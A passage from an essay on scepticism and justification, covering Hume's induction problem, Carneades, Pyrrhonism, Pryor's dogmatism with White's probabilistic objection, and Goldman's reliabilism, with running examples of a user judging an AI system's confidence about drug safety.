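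Externalists tend to reject step 1 if "experience" means all of the woman's evidence. They say that when she sees a leaflet, she has evidence that a dreamer lacks, even though she couldn't tell the two situations apart. Pryor objects to step 3 because he does not think she needs independent support for believing that she isn't being deceived before she can trust her eyes.

### Past success and the next case

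David Hume's best-known sceptical argument takes the ordinary world for granted. It appears in the *Treatise* and again, more clearly, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Bread has nourished us in the past, so we expect the next loaf to do so. Hume asked what supports the expectation:

1. Past success supports future success only if we have reason to think that the future will resemble the past.
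2. Logic does not supply that reason, because we can imagine without contradiction that nature changes.
3. Experience does not supply it either, because every argument from past experience to the future already assumes that the future will resemble the past.
4. Nothing else could supply it.
5. So past success does not support future success.

Hume saw that weakening "the next loaf will nourish me" to "the next loaf will probably nourish me" does not answer the sceptic, because the weaker prediction is also drawn from past loaves. A credence of 0.9 therefore faces the same problem as a credence of 1. A user who hears that a system was right on 900 of its last 1,000 questions faces this problem too, since any confidence they form about its next answer is drawn from past answers.

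Probability theory alone does not justify expecting past success to continue. Suppose a system has answered ten questions, all correctly, and someone wants a credence that it will get the eleventh right. She might have begun by treating all 2,048 possible sequences of right and wrong answers to eleven questions as equally probable. Only two of those sequences start with ten right answers, and they differ on the eleventh, so her credence is still one half. It would be one half even after a million successes. If she had instead begun by treating every long-run success rate as equally probable, her credence would now be 11/12. Both starting points obey the laws of probability, so those laws give no reason to prefer either. Most people would find the first one absurd, but probably because they already expect the future to resemble the past.

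Hume's opponents have attacked almost every step of his argument. Some philosophers deny step 1, arguing that an inference can be good even if the person making it cannot defend the principle behind it. Karl Popper accepted the conclusion but denied that science needs induction, since scientists can propose bold theories and try to refute them. His view leaves it unclear why a theory's survival of past tests should be a reason to rely on it in the future.

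Hans Reichenbach also accepted that nobody can prove induction will work, and offered a practical defence of it. If we always posit that the long-run frequency is the one observed so far, and correct the posit as new cases arrive, our posits must eventually come as close as we like to the long-run frequency, provided there is one. If the frequency never settles, no method can find a long-run value. But many other rules have the same guarantee. A rule that adds 5/n to the observed frequency after n cases gives a figure 0.5 above that frequency after ten cases and only 0.005 above it after a thousand, and it converges on the same value. Reichenbach's defence therefore gives no reason to prefer his rule after ten cases, which is a problem for a user who has to decide about her tablets without waiting for the long run.

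Scholars disagree about whether Hume wanted to condemn induction or only to show that we rely on it from habit rather than reasoning. He went on using it himself. Later in the *Enquiry* he wrote that "A wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence", and he applied that rule to reports of miracles.

### Carneades's persuasive impressions

The Stoics objected that a sceptic who accepts nothing as true has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Carneades, who headed the Academy in the middle of the second century BC, answered that the sceptic can follow impressions that are *pithanos*, or persuasive. Cicero translated this as *probabilis*, the ancestor of "probable", but the word meant something that invites approval and did not imply a numerical probability.

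In Cicero's example, a wise man about to sail four miles to Puteoli does not know that he will arrive. But if the crew is reliable, the helmsman is good and the weather is calm, it will seem probable to him that he will get there safely, and he goes aboard. Cicero adds that the Stoics also sail, sow crops and marry on nothing better than probability. He contrasts such matters with whether the number of the stars is odd or even, where neither answer is more persuasive.

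Persuasive impressions come in grades. In the stock example, a man hurrying into a dark room sees a coil of rope and takes it for a snake. That impression is persuasive but unchecked. If he looks longer and sees that the thing is the wrong colour and does not move, he takes it for a rope instead, and this new impression has survived some checking. Impressions of the highest grade survive close examination and conflict with nothing else he has observed. How thoroughly he should check depends on how much time he has and how much is at stake.

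Carneades gave no arithmetic, but an example can illustrate his view. Suppose a man's credence in an impression is 0.6, and he can run a check that 95% of true impressions pass and 30% of false ones pass. His credence should be 0.83 after one pass, 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. It keeps rising but never reaches 1, which fits Carneades's claim that no amount of checking removes all chance of error. These figures assume that the checks are independent, so looking at the rope three times from the doorway would not have the same effect.

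Barnes (1998), in *Carneades (214–129 BC)*, notes that even Carneades's immediate successors disputed how the grades fit with his scepticism. On one interpretation, the wise person follows persuasive impressions without believing them. On the other, he forms opinions but remembers that they may be wrong. Thorsrud (2002), in *Cicero on His Academic Predecessors*, finds it hard to see why the mere possibility of deception should have stopped an Academic from accepting a plausible belief. A Stoic sage had a reason to hold out for certainty, because he expected to get it. The Pyrrhonists avoided belief because they thought it disturbed one's peace of mind.

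Relying on what is persuasive also gave the Academics an answer to a standard objection. The Stoics asked how they could know that nothing can be known. Carneades made no exception for this claim, and Cicero says that the wise man holds it as he holds his other views, as probable rather than known.

### From no certainty to no confidence

Lucullus thought the Academics were not entitled to rely on persuasive impressions. He argued that one must be able to recognise the truth to say that an impression resembles it, and the Academics had denied that anyone can. He compared them to someone who takes out a man's eyes and then claims to have left him everything there is to see. Lewis made much the same complaint some two thousand years later when he demanded a starting point that is certain.

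The complaint rests on confusing a sign that is never wrong with one that is usually right. If a person has 1,000 impressions that are alike in every way she can detect, and 950 are true and 50 false, then each true one has a false counterpart that she cannot tell from it. Step 3 of the Academic argument therefore holds, and none of the impressions gives her certainty. But a credence of 0.95 in each would be far better than 0.5 or 1. The right degree of confidence depends on how common false impressions of the same kind are, while the Academic argument concerns only whether they are possible.

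Lucullus could still ask how anyone found out that 950 were true. People ordinarily find out by checking later, when they walk up to the tower or arrive at Puteoli. These checks are fallible too, which is tolerable if their error rates are roughly known, but applying their results to the next impression requires induction. So doubts about certainty are not by themselves doubts about every degree of confidence. The criterion problem and Hume's argument do apply to every degree. They would apply even if some of our impressions were certain, because we could be sure of what we see now without knowing how often similar sights will mislead us tomorrow.

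The Pyrrhonists challenged every degree of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) contrasts modern scepticism, which questions whether knowledge is possible, with Pyrrhonian scepticism, which questions whether belief is rational. A Pyrrhonist opposes each argument with another of equal force. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus defines "equal" to mean that neither side is more probable than the other, which rules out Carneades's grades of probability.

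An equally strong opposing argument is probably not always available. When Sextus cannot refute a theory, he suggests that an undiscovered opposing theory may already exist, just as the present theory did before anyone discovered it. But there may equally be undiscovered arguments for the present theory. A long history of overturned theories would be a better reason for doubt, but to use it he would have to infer from the past to the future. Sextus also says only that the two sides appear equal to him. If they do not appear equal to the user who has read the leaflet, he has given her no reason to treat them as equal.

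Suspending judgement is also different from having a credence of one half. If the user spreads her confidence evenly over "safe" and "not safe", she gets 1/2 for safe. If she spreads it evenly over "safe", "mildly harmful" and "dangerous", she gets 1/3. Her ignorance is the same in both cases, so it cannot justify either figure. A sceptic who tells her to replace the system's 90% with 50% is recommending a credence, and he should give her grounds for it.

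Sextus Empiricus says that sceptics live by appearances, and he lists four guides: nature, bodily feelings such as hunger and thirst, laws and customs, and the practical arts. A Pyrrhonist with a headache could take what physicians usually prescribe without believing that it is safe. If a chatbot contradicted the physician, custom might favour the physician, but Sextus could not say that the physician was more likely to be right.

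## Dogmatism and foundations that can be overturned

Sextus Empiricus went along with appearances without believing that things were as they appeared. *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (Pryor 2000) defends the dogmatist view that an appearance can be enough to justify that belief. If it looks to a woman as if there is a hand in front of her, that experience gives her justification for believing there is one. She needs no prior reason to trust her eyes and no argument that she isn't dreaming.

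Pryor describes the justification as *immediate*, meaning that it does not rest on her justification for believing anything else. It is also *prima facie*, meaning that further evidence can defeat it. She might learn that nobody else is in the room, that the light is too poor to make out a hand, that her eyes are faulty or that a hologram explains what she sees. If she has no such evidence, she is justified all things considered, and she does not have to show that none exists.

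Much of what people say they see lacks this kind of justification. A driver whose fuel gauge reads "E" may believe at once that she is out of petrol, but her justification depends on what she knows about cars and gauges. Pryor therefore limits his claim to "perceptually basic" propositions, which a person seems to see are true, but not by seeing something else. "There is a policeman ahead" isn't basic if we see that it is true by seeing a figure in a blue coat. Pryor leaves it to psychologists to find out whether "there is a hand" is basic, or only "there is a flesh-coloured surface of such a shape".

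### A foundation without certainty

Pryor's foundations are claims about hands and lights, and any of them may be false, whereas Lewis wanted starting points that were certain. "Immediate" describes the source of a justification, not its strength. The woman does not use "I am having an experience as of a hand" as a premise, and she need not even have noticed that she is having one. Moretti explains in *In defence of dogmatism* that the chain of reasons can end with the experience because, while beliefs can be justified or unjustified, it seems to make no sense to ask what justifies an experience.

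Laurence BonJour once held that, for a person's belief to be justified, she also needs a reason to think that it has whatever feature makes it justified. Pryor replies that this confuses being justified in believing that there is a hand with being justified in a more sophisticated belief about one's own justification.

This does not commit Pryor to saying that Norman is justified. He thinks experiences justify beliefs because of their "phenomenal force", meaning that when we have them, we feel as if we could tell that something is so. A conviction about the President that simply appears in Norman's mind may lack that force, even if he can't resist it.

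### The premise that Pryor rejects

Pryor thinks that the sceptic's best argument is about the order in which our justifications support one another:

1. If a person has justification for believing that no demon is deceiving her, it rests partly on what she has perceived.
2. Perception justifies her beliefs only if she has antecedent justification for believing that no demon is deceiving her.
3. So perception does not justify her beliefs.

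"Antecedent" refers to support, not time. If a detective accuses the butler because the murderer was left-handed, he needs evidence of the left-handedness that does not assume the butler's guilt. Premise 2 requires similarly independent evidence against the demon, and premise 1 implies that the woman cannot have it.

Pryor grants premise 1 for the sake of argument and rejects premise 2. If the perceiver's justification for believing that there is a hand is immediate, it does not rest on anything about demons, so the obvious reason for requiring her to rule them out first no longer applies. She would have to rule out a deception if she got ordinary evidence of one, such as a ticker tape across her visual field with the message that she is a brain in a vat. Pryor rejects the underdetermination argument for the same reason.

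This would not convert a sceptic, and Pryor does not expect it to. He wants to show that we can keep our ordinary view of perception without accepting the premises the sceptic needs. His main evidence for dogmatism is that it is the natural thing to say. If someone asks the woman what justifies her belief, she will answer that she can simply see the hand.

Silins, in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, agrees with Pryor about the hand but finds this argument too quick, because people who think she also needs independent reasons to believe she isn't being deceived can accept that it looks to her as if there is a hand. Silins suggests adding "and she has good reason to believe that no demon is deceiving her". The addition sounds beside the point, but that may only show that demons are not worth mentioning in conversation. His stronger argument is that a well-founded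 belief has to be based on what justifies it, and people hardly ever base their perceptual beliefs on reasons for rejecting deceptions. If perceptual justification included such reasons, few of our perceptual beliefs would be well founded.

### Huemer's broader principle

The American philosopher Michael Huemer defends a broader view, phenomenal conservatism. He holds that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it, provided she has no defeaters. His principle covers memories, moral intuitions and steps in a proof as well as perception.

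Huemer argues that rejecting the principle is self-defeating, because anyone who rejects it relies on how things seem to them. A critic could reply that only some seemings justify beliefs, perhaps those with a reliable source, and that the seemings behind her rejection are among them.

Wright, in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, raises a separate difficulty for Pryor's narrower view. On Pryor's account, a perceptually basic belief can be false only if the person misperceives something. But someone looking at a perfect plastic hand may perceive it correctly, since it does look like a hand. Then only the belief "here is something that looks like a hand" would be basic, and dogmatism would not explain how she gets from that to the belief that it is a hand.

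### The perfect fake

The possibility of fake hands also raises a problem for dogmatism when we consider the woman's credences. White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that an appearance justifies a belief only if one has independent justification for rejecting the alternatives that would look the same.

Suppose a man is about to roll up a long sleeve. The woman watching him has a credence of 0.6 that he has a real hand (H), 0.1 that he has a perfect fake (S) and 0.3 that he has neither (perhaps he has a hook). Then she sees what looks like a hand.

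| Possibility | Credence before | Probability of this appearance | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand (H) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Perfect fake (S) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.143 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The appearance had a probability of 0.7, so her credence in a real hand rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.7, or 0.857. But her credence in a fake also rises, from 0.1 to 0.143, so her credence that it is *not* a fake falls from 0.9 to 0.857. The experience rules out the hook but leaves the odds of a real hand against a fake at six to one.

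So the experience cannot justify her in ruling out the fake. This is awkward for Pryor, who was inclined to think that perceiving a hand also justifies us in rejecting the sceptic's alternatives.

There is a further consequence. A real hand is not a fake, so "this is a real hand" can never be more probable than "this is not a fake". If E is the appearance, then

P(H | E) ≤ P(not-S | E) < P(not-S).

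So she must be less confident after looking that there is a hand than she was before looking that there would be no fake. If her credence in a real hand rose from 0.6 to 0.99, her initial credence in the fake must have been no more than about 0.006. White concludes that she already needed justification for dismissing the fake before she looked, which is very close to the premise Pryor rejected.

Moretti retells one of White's examples. While you are asleep, someone draws one of three cards at random and follows its instructions: leave your hands alone, replace them with fakes, or cut them off and leave the stumps. You know about the cards. When you wake, your credence that you do not have fake hands should be 2/3. Once you see what look like hands, it should fall to 1/2.

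The troublesome alternative does not have to conflict with the belief. *A Puzzle for Dogmatism* gives an example in which a table is equally likely to be red or white, and the light has a one-third chance of being red and is otherwise white. Suppose the table looks red unless both it and the light are white. Seeing that the table looks red then raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 3/4, but also raises the probability that the light is red from 1/3 to 1/2.

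### What the arithmetic shows about justification

Dogmatists can accept these calculations and still dispute what they show about justification. Silins agrees that the experience does not justify the woman in rejecting the fake, and thinks she must have some other justification for rejecting it. He distinguishes having a justification from relying on it. Whenever her experience justifies her in believing that there is a hand, she also has justification for believing that all hands are hands, but her belief in the hand does not rest on this. Perhaps she is justified by default in rejecting a fake as long as she has no reason to suspect one. A reason to suspect one would also defeat her justification for believing in the hand, so the two justifications would be linked even though neither supported the other.

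Moretti objects that Silins has not explained why the justification for rejecting the fake must be *stronger* than the resulting justification for believing in the hand. He thinks many philosophers would say this is because the belief in the hand rests on the rejection of the fake. But the laws of probability already explain it, since a claim is never more probable than what it entails, whichever of the two we learn first. Silins therefore seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

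Moretti's own defence is that White's calculation uses the wrong evidence. White updates on the belief that it *looks* as if there is a hand. For a dogmatist, the evidence is an experience that presents a hand as really there, which is incompatible with the hand being fake. Moretti concludes that the experience alone should lower the perceiver's confidence that the hand is fake. If she then reflects on how things look to her and can work out what this implies, her confidence should instead follow White's calculation.

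Moretti gives the example of a room with two red walls and two white ones, where a hidden red light makes one of the white walls look red. A person who knows this faces a wall chosen at random, opens her eyes and sees red. Moretti supposes that she at first has prima facie justification for fully believing that the wall is red. Once she reflects that it looks red, her credence should be 2/3. It is hard to accept that she should be fully confident at first, because one in three of the people who see red in that room will be facing a white wall, whether or not they reflect on their experience. Moretti also concedes that his defence may make dogmatism ineffective against the sceptic for anyone who can reflect, unless sceptical hypotheses have no definite prior probability.

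Other philosophers change the probability model so that seeing a hand can support "this is not a fake". In an unpublished manuscript, Pryor allows a person's credences in a claim and its denial to add up to less than 1. For example, someone who knows nothing about fakes might have a credence of 0.1 in "fake" and 0.3 in "not a fake", leaving 0.6 uncommitted. Her experience could then raise the 0.3. Brian Weatherson replaces single probabilities with ranges and uses a different rule for updating. Peter Kung keeps the usual probabilities but redefines confirmation, so that evidence can confirm a claim without making it more probable.

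These proposals have some appeal, because having no information about fakes is different from assigning them a particular probability. They don't help when the person knows the chances, as in White's card example. Silins regards a new model as a last resort and asks for reasons to adopt it that are independent of this puzzle.

### Wright's unearned entitlement

Crispin Wright accepts the sceptic's second premise and tries to resist the first. (Pryor calls this position "conservative", though it is unrelated to Huemer's phenomenal conservatism.) Wright thinks experience is evidence only against a background of other information. Brightness outside a bedroom window may be evidence of a setting moon or of a car's headlight, depending on what one knows about the lunar cycle and the position of the room. Similarly, he says, an experience as of a hand supports "here is a hand" only for someone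 who is already entitled to assume that there is a material world and that her senses are a fairly reliable guide to it.

Wright proposes that we have an *entitlement* to such assumptions, a rational warrant that does not consist of evidence and that we do not have to earn. He compares it to welfare state benefits.

Wright's best argument against dogmatism concerns a drug trial. Half the volunteers take a pill that inverts their experience of colour, half take a placebo, and nobody knows who took which. A volunteer who sees a red-looking wall has no good reason to believe either that it is red or that her vision is faulty, because her evidence is evenly balanced. Wright asks why balanced evidence should destroy her justification if having no evidence would leave it intact. A dogmatist can answer that a 50% chance of having taken the pill is itself evidence of trouble, which people outside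 the trial do not have. But he then has to say how large the chance must be before it matters. Pryor mentions a person who learns that she is a brain in a vat on seven mornings out of ten, calls such cases "more problematic", and leaves them aside.

Young children are a problem for Wright's view. Six-year-old Sophie sees her cat in its basket and believes that it is there. Wright admits that we are inclined to call her belief warranted, though she cannot yet think about whether her eyes are reliable. To explain this, he tentatively suggests that the standard for warrant rises once a person understands how vision can fail.

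Moretti reports a dispute about whether the entitlement is connected to truth or is only a practical permission. He also doubts that degrees of trust are credences. White's calculation needs a starting credence, but permission to assume that there is no fake does not determine whether the woman's should be 0.9 or 0.999.

### Seemings produced by desire

Neither the fake hand nor the drug trial involves any fault in how the person thinks. Chris Tucker, who defends dogmatism, discusses a version of Peter Markie's example of a wishful gold prospector. An expert and a novice look at the same pebble, and it seems to both to be gold. The expert has learned to recognise gold, but the pebble seems to be gold to the novice only because he badly wants it to be. If a seeming justifies a belief merely by being a seeming, the two are equally justified as long as the novice does not realise what produced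 his. That looks wrong, because the novice would have gained a justification for believing the pebble is gold just by wanting it to be.

Pryor can say that "this is gold" is not perceptually basic for the novice, but Huemer cannot. Even Pryor has to consider a desire that makes the pebble look yellower. He discusses a similar case, in which people who take an object for a carrot see it as more orange. He thinks this does not affect their justification, since sunglasses also change what we see and nobody objects to those. Unlike the novice's desire, however, sunglasses do not make things look the way the wearer hopes they are.

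Some defenders accept that the novice is justified and add that he is to blame for his wishful thinking, or that he lacks knowledge. This reply is less convincing for degrees of confidence. Suppose that one shiny pebble in a hundred is gold, and that all of them seem to the novice to be gold. His credence that a given pebble is gold should stay at 0.01. If 95% of gold pebbles and 1% of the others seem to the expert to be gold, her credence should rise to 0.49 when a pebble seems to her to be gold. The difference comes from how well each person's seemings track gold, even though the seemings may feel exactly alike.

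Reliabilists can therefore treat the two prospectors differently, but White's objection is harder for them to escape. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, note that it also applies to some reliabilists, who think that a person with reliable eyesight can learn from how things look without first having a reason to think her eyesight reliable. These reliabilists also face the worry that she could then check her eyesight merely by using it. Even if her eyesight is reliable, if she starts with a credence of 0.1 in a perfect fake, her credence in a real hand must end up below 0.9. A reliabilist can at least say that she is justified in starting with a low credence in a fake because fakes are in fact rare where she lives, even if she has no evidence of this.

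### How much confidence an experience supports

Pryor allows that an experience may provide only slight justification, so that a person is barely more justified in believing a claim than in denying it. He thinks the justification is often enough for knowledge, but he gives no rule for working out how strong it is. Silins adds that a glance at a city skyline might present exactly 11,122 lights without justifying anyone in believing that there are that many. He also leaves open whether an experience gives a belief some support by itself and more when combined with independent reasons to think the experience isn't deceptive.

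Jeffrey's rule also left open how much confidence a blurred test supports. A dogmatist can say that a clear look supports more confidence than a blurred one. To say how much more, he would need to know how often such looks mislead, and Pryor believes that our experiences would give us perceptual justification however unreliable they were. Dogmatism may explain how the woman can be justified in believing what she sees before anyone has tested her eyesight, but it does not determine how confident she should be.

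Dogmatism helps the user with two drugs even less. Her experience may give her immediate justification for believing that her screen shows "90%". But her belief that the drugs are safe is more like the driver's belief about being out of petrol, and it depends on what else she has reason to believe about the system. Some philosophers extend dogmatism to what other people tell us, but Pryor's argument is only about perception. His argument could apply to the system's own confidence only if the system had experiences, and the "90%" on the screen is no evidence that it does.

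## Reliabilism about justified belief

Reliabilists reject Pryor's view that even unreliable experiences would justify beliefs. They hold that seeing justifies beliefs because it usually produces true ones, and that if it usually produced false ones, even the most vivid visual experience would not justify them.

### From a thermometer to a theory

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote, in a short piece published in 1931, that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and comes from a reliable process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody noticed at the time. In 1973 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong compared beliefs to thermometer readings. When a good thermometer reads 20 degrees, the laws of nature ensure that the temperature is 20 degrees. Armstrong thought that if laws of nature connect a person's belief that it is raining to the rain she sees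 in the same way, then she knows that it is raining. She does not need to know about those laws.

Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* gives a looser version of this idea for justification, called *indicator reliabilism*, on which a belief is justified if it, or the ground on which the person bases it, reliably indicates the truth. According to *process reliabilism*, justification depends instead on how the belief was formed. The standard statement of this view is Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), which tries to explain justification without terms that already imply it, such as "evidence" or "good reason".

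Goldman began with counterexamples to older proposals. One proposal was that a belief is justified if the person cannot doubt it. But during the Watergate scandal, an admirer of President Nixon might have been so dazzled by the presidency that no evidence could make him doubt Nixon's honesty, and that would not make his belief justified. Another proposal was that a belief is justified if it cannot be false. Goldman imagined a brain state that always comes with the belief that one is in it. If a surgeon triggers that state, the patient suddenly believes that he is in it. His belief must be true, but it does not seem justified. This case also counts against comparing beliefs to thermometer readings, since the patient's belief is a perfect indicator of his brain state.

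Goldman concluded that such proposals fail because they ignore what causes a belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error. Perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning produce justified beliefs, most of which are true.

### Goldman's clauses

Goldman's theory has two main clauses:

1. If a belief results directly from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input, it is justified.
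2. If a belief results directly from a process that does take beliefs as input, it is justified if the process is *conditionally* reliable and the input beliefs are themselves justified.

A closing clause adds that no other beliefs are justified.

A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs. It need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman does not say exactly how reliable a process must be to justify a belief. By "process" he means a general way of turning inputs into beliefs, because a single event has no success rate. The rate depends on how broadly one describes the process, for example as "vision" or as "glancing at distant animals". Choosing the right description is difficult, and philosophers call this the generality problem.

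A process is conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. Suppose a woman reads on a packet that each tablet contains 500 milligrams and works out that two contain 1,000. Her belief about one tablet comes from perception and is justified under the first clause. Her belief about two comes from multiplication and is justified under the second. If she had only guessed the figure for one tablet, her multiplication would still have been conditionally reliable, but her belief about two would have been unjustified.

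Memory also falls under the second clause, so a person can be justified in a belief without being able to say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Goldman's later example of Sally, who read about the health benefits of broccoli in a newspaper's science section. A year later she still believes in them but has forgotten her source. Her belief is justified because she formed it on good evidence. If she had read the same story in an untrustworthy publication, her belief would be unjustified, or much less justified, even if she could not now tell the difference.

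Goldman acknowledged that a series of fairly reliable processes can be very unreliable as a whole. Suppose a perceptual belief has a 90% chance of being true, and each of nine inferences from it turns a true premise into a true conclusion 90% of the time. If false premises always led to false conclusions, the last belief would be true only 35% of the time, but it would still be justified under the two clauses. If half the conclusions drawn from false premises happened to be true, which is the kind of possibility Lewis left out, the figure would be about 83%. Goldman replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that one could strengthen the theory to avoid it.

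Goldman thought the theory needed a condition about defeaters. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year are not real. He has excellent reason to trust them but goes on believing his memories, which are accurate. His memory is reliable, but he does not seem justified. Goldman rejected the remedy of requiring Jones to have a reliably formed belief that his memory is reliable, because young children and animals have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from. He proposed instead that a belief is justified only if the person had no other reliable process available that would have led them to drop it. Jones could have thought through what his parents told him, so his belief fails this test. Goldman meant that people should make proper use of the evidence they have, not that they must always look for more.

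Jack Lyons and Bob Beddor have both objected that this condition fails when one defeater defeats another. Suppose Alice sees a red vase, and a usually truthful friend tells her that it is a white vase under a red light. Alice then learns that the friend was joking. She is again justified in believing that the vase is red, but she could still have taken the friend's word, which would have led her to drop the belief.

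### Where the regress ends

Zalabardo (2006), in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, sets out the regress as an argument about "warrant", the feature that turns a true belief into knowledge, leaving certain cases of luck aside:

1. A belief has warrant only if the believer has adequate evidence for it.
2. Adequate evidence always consists of other warranted beliefs that she takes to make the belief likely.
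3. A circle of beliefs cannot give warrant.
4. So nobody with a finite number of beliefs has any that are warranted.

A coherentist rejects step 3. Pryor would reject step 2, since he thinks an experience can serve as evidence. A reliabilist rejects step 1, because on this view the first beliefs in a chain are warranted if a reliable process produced them, whether or not the believer has any evidence that the process is reliable.

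Foundationalists who build on the judgements of the researcher who counted mutant bacteria still have to explain what makes those judgements good enough. For Goldman, they are good enough because the researcher's way of recognising mutants was usually right. It did not have to be infallible, and she did not have to prove it reliable before using it. Goldman accepts the label "foundationalism" for his theory but stresses that his foundations lie in a belief's history and that the believer may have no access to them.

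Goldman's theory is harder to apply to the user who believes that two drugs are safe because she read it on a screen. He counts only processes within the believer's nervous system, so what matters is how well she handles what she reads. Sanford Goldberg thinks the reliability of the source matters too. Suppose an informant's perception is slightly too unreliable to justify her belief, and a listener who handles testimony well believes what she says. Goldberg argues that the listener's belief is not justified either. If he is right, and the same holds for machines, whether the user's belief is justified depends partly on how the system produced its answer.

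### Refusing the sceptic's demand

Sextus argued that to pick out the true claims, one first needs a method one has reason to trust. A reliabilist replies that the method only has to be trustworthy, even if one has no prior reason to trust it. The reliabilist thus rejects the sceptic's demand for proof rather than meeting it.

Beddor illustrates this with Gwen, who believes that there is an external world and that it is roughly as it appears. In her world, and in others like it, these beliefs are true, so they are reliable and, according to the reliabilist, justified, even if Gwen cannot rule out that a demon is deceiving her. But someone who wonders whether she is in Gwen's position learns from this only that her own beliefs are justified if her world is like Gwen's.

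Critics think this avoids the question. BonJour wrote in 1985 that Descartes would not have been impressed to hear that his beliefs were justified if they were reliably caused, whether or not he had any reason to think they were. BonJour said that earlier philosophers would have thought anyone who suggested this "hopelessly confused" or "simply changing the subject" (quoted in Hauptli 2013, *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*).

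Zalabardo replies that BonJour himself treated the regress as an argument that no belief can have warrant. If reliabilism is true, step 1 of that argument is false and the conclusion does not follow. This seems right, but it does not answer a different worry, which Hauptli quotes from the philosopher Michael Williams. Once someone accepts that we may know many things by being reliable, the sceptic can ask what reason we have to think that we do know them. The reliabilist can reply that we are justified in believing that our eyes are reliable if that belief also comes from a reliable process. But this answer is also conditional, and it seems to let people use their eyes to show that their eyes are reliable, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

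Hauptli suggests that an externalist can trace the sceptic's challenge to the internalist assumption that a justified person must be able to find her justification. This is a fair reply to someone who says Gwen's beliefs cannot be justified unless she can prove that they are. But it doesn't help someone who wants to find out whether a particular source is reliable.

### Norman, and whether reliability is enough

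According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process forms it. On this view, reliability is both necessary and sufficient for justification. BonJour's example of Norman, a clairvoyant, is a challenge to the claim that reliability is sufficient.

BonJour led up to Norman with easier cases. Samantha believes through clairvoyance that the President is in New York, but she has good evidence that he is somewhere else. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody is clairvoyant. Goldman can say that both women ignored a defeater. To block this reply, BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence either way.

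BonJour also imagined that Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and has to bet on one of his two beliefs. BonJour thought that he should bet on the belief about the Attorney General. A reliabilist might explain that Norman has reason to trust his ordinary sources but no reason to trust a conviction with no apparent source. That is plausible, but it concedes that something other than reliability affects how Norman should act.

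Some reliabilists reply by trying to explain away the impression that Norman is unjustified. In 1992 Goldman suggested that people carry mental lists of approved and disapproved ways of forming beliefs, based on what they think has worked in the actual world. When they judge a new case, they check whether the process resembles something on a list. Clairvoyance resembles the supposed psychic powers on most people's disapproved lists, so they call Norman unjustified even after BonJour has told them that Norman's power is reliable. This theory primarily explains why people make the judgement, so someone can accept it and still ask whether the judgement is correct.

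Zalabardo similarly points out that many readers are so sure clairvoyance does not exist that they may be unable to set this aside when thinking about Norman. But he grants that the same problem affects examples that favour reliabilism. When we judge that someone who sees a train coming knows that it is, we may be assuming that she has reason to trust her eyes.

BonJour's deeper complaint was that Norman is irresponsible, because he has a duty to reflect critically on his beliefs. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, objects that most people can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart. They use a sense they have never heard of, and would deny having if they think there are only five. This doesn't make them irresponsible. Unlike Norman, though, they have found throughout their lives that their legs were where they expected them to be.

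Zalabardo describes Clara, who is lost in the Marrakech souk and firmly convinced of where her hotel is. If she has no map and nobody to ask, she has done all she can to find out, and Norman may have too. But Clara could still hold her opinion less firmly. Doing your best to find an answer does not entitle you to be sure of it.

Other reliabilists accept that Norman is unjustified and look for what he lacks. In 1986 Goldman suggested that Norman's belief has a defeater, since an ordinary person's general knowledge gives him reason to doubt that he is clairvoyant. This conflicts with BonJour's stipulation, and Zalabardo notes that Goldman later seemed less confident of the suggestion.

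Jack Lyons argues that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a "primal system", one that has developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints and whose outputs do not come from reasoning the person can introspect. Vision is such a system. Lyons thinks readers imagine Norman's clairvoyance as a recent accident, perhaps caused by radioactive waste or a neurosurgeon's prank, and clairvoyance acquired that way does not qualify. If Norman had instead developed clairvoyance from infancy, as children develop sight, it would seem to qualify, although he would have no more evidence for it than before. Anyone who still thinks him unjustified in that case will not be satisfied with Lyons's condition.

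### The deceived thinker, and whether reliability is needed

A second objection, which Stewart Cohen and several others published in the mid-1980s, targets the claim that a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it. Beddor presents it through Ben, who has the same basic beliefs as Gwen but lives in a world where a demon makes appearances systematically misleading. Ben's perceptual beliefs are mostly false. Perception is therefore unreliable in his world, so simple reliabilism implies that these beliefs are unjustified. But everything looks to him as it looks to Gwen, and he reasons just as carefully. Many people find it hard to accept that she is justified and he is not.

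Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem. Descartes's demon threatened our own beliefs, but the new problem is about how to judge someone else's, so it arises even if ours are perfectly reliable.

A reliabilist can judge Ben's perception by how reliable perception is in the *actual* world. Goldman had already considered this rule for the opposite case, in which a benevolent demon makes people's wishes come true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable, but most people would not call the resulting beliefs justified. Under the rule they are unjustified, because wishful thinking is unreliable in the actual world. The same rule makes Ben's perceptual beliefs justified.

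But suppose, as Goldman did, that a benevolent demon exists in the actual world, has been lazy until now, and is about to start granting wishes. Wishful thinking would then have a very good long-run record here, and the rule would count the beliefs it produces as justified. Goldman responded that our judgements depend on which processes we *believe* to be reliable. This may well be true, but it leaves open whether the beliefs we call justified really are. Juan Comesaña argues instead that "Ben is justified" has two readings, and is true if we measure reliability in our world but false if we measure it in Ben's.

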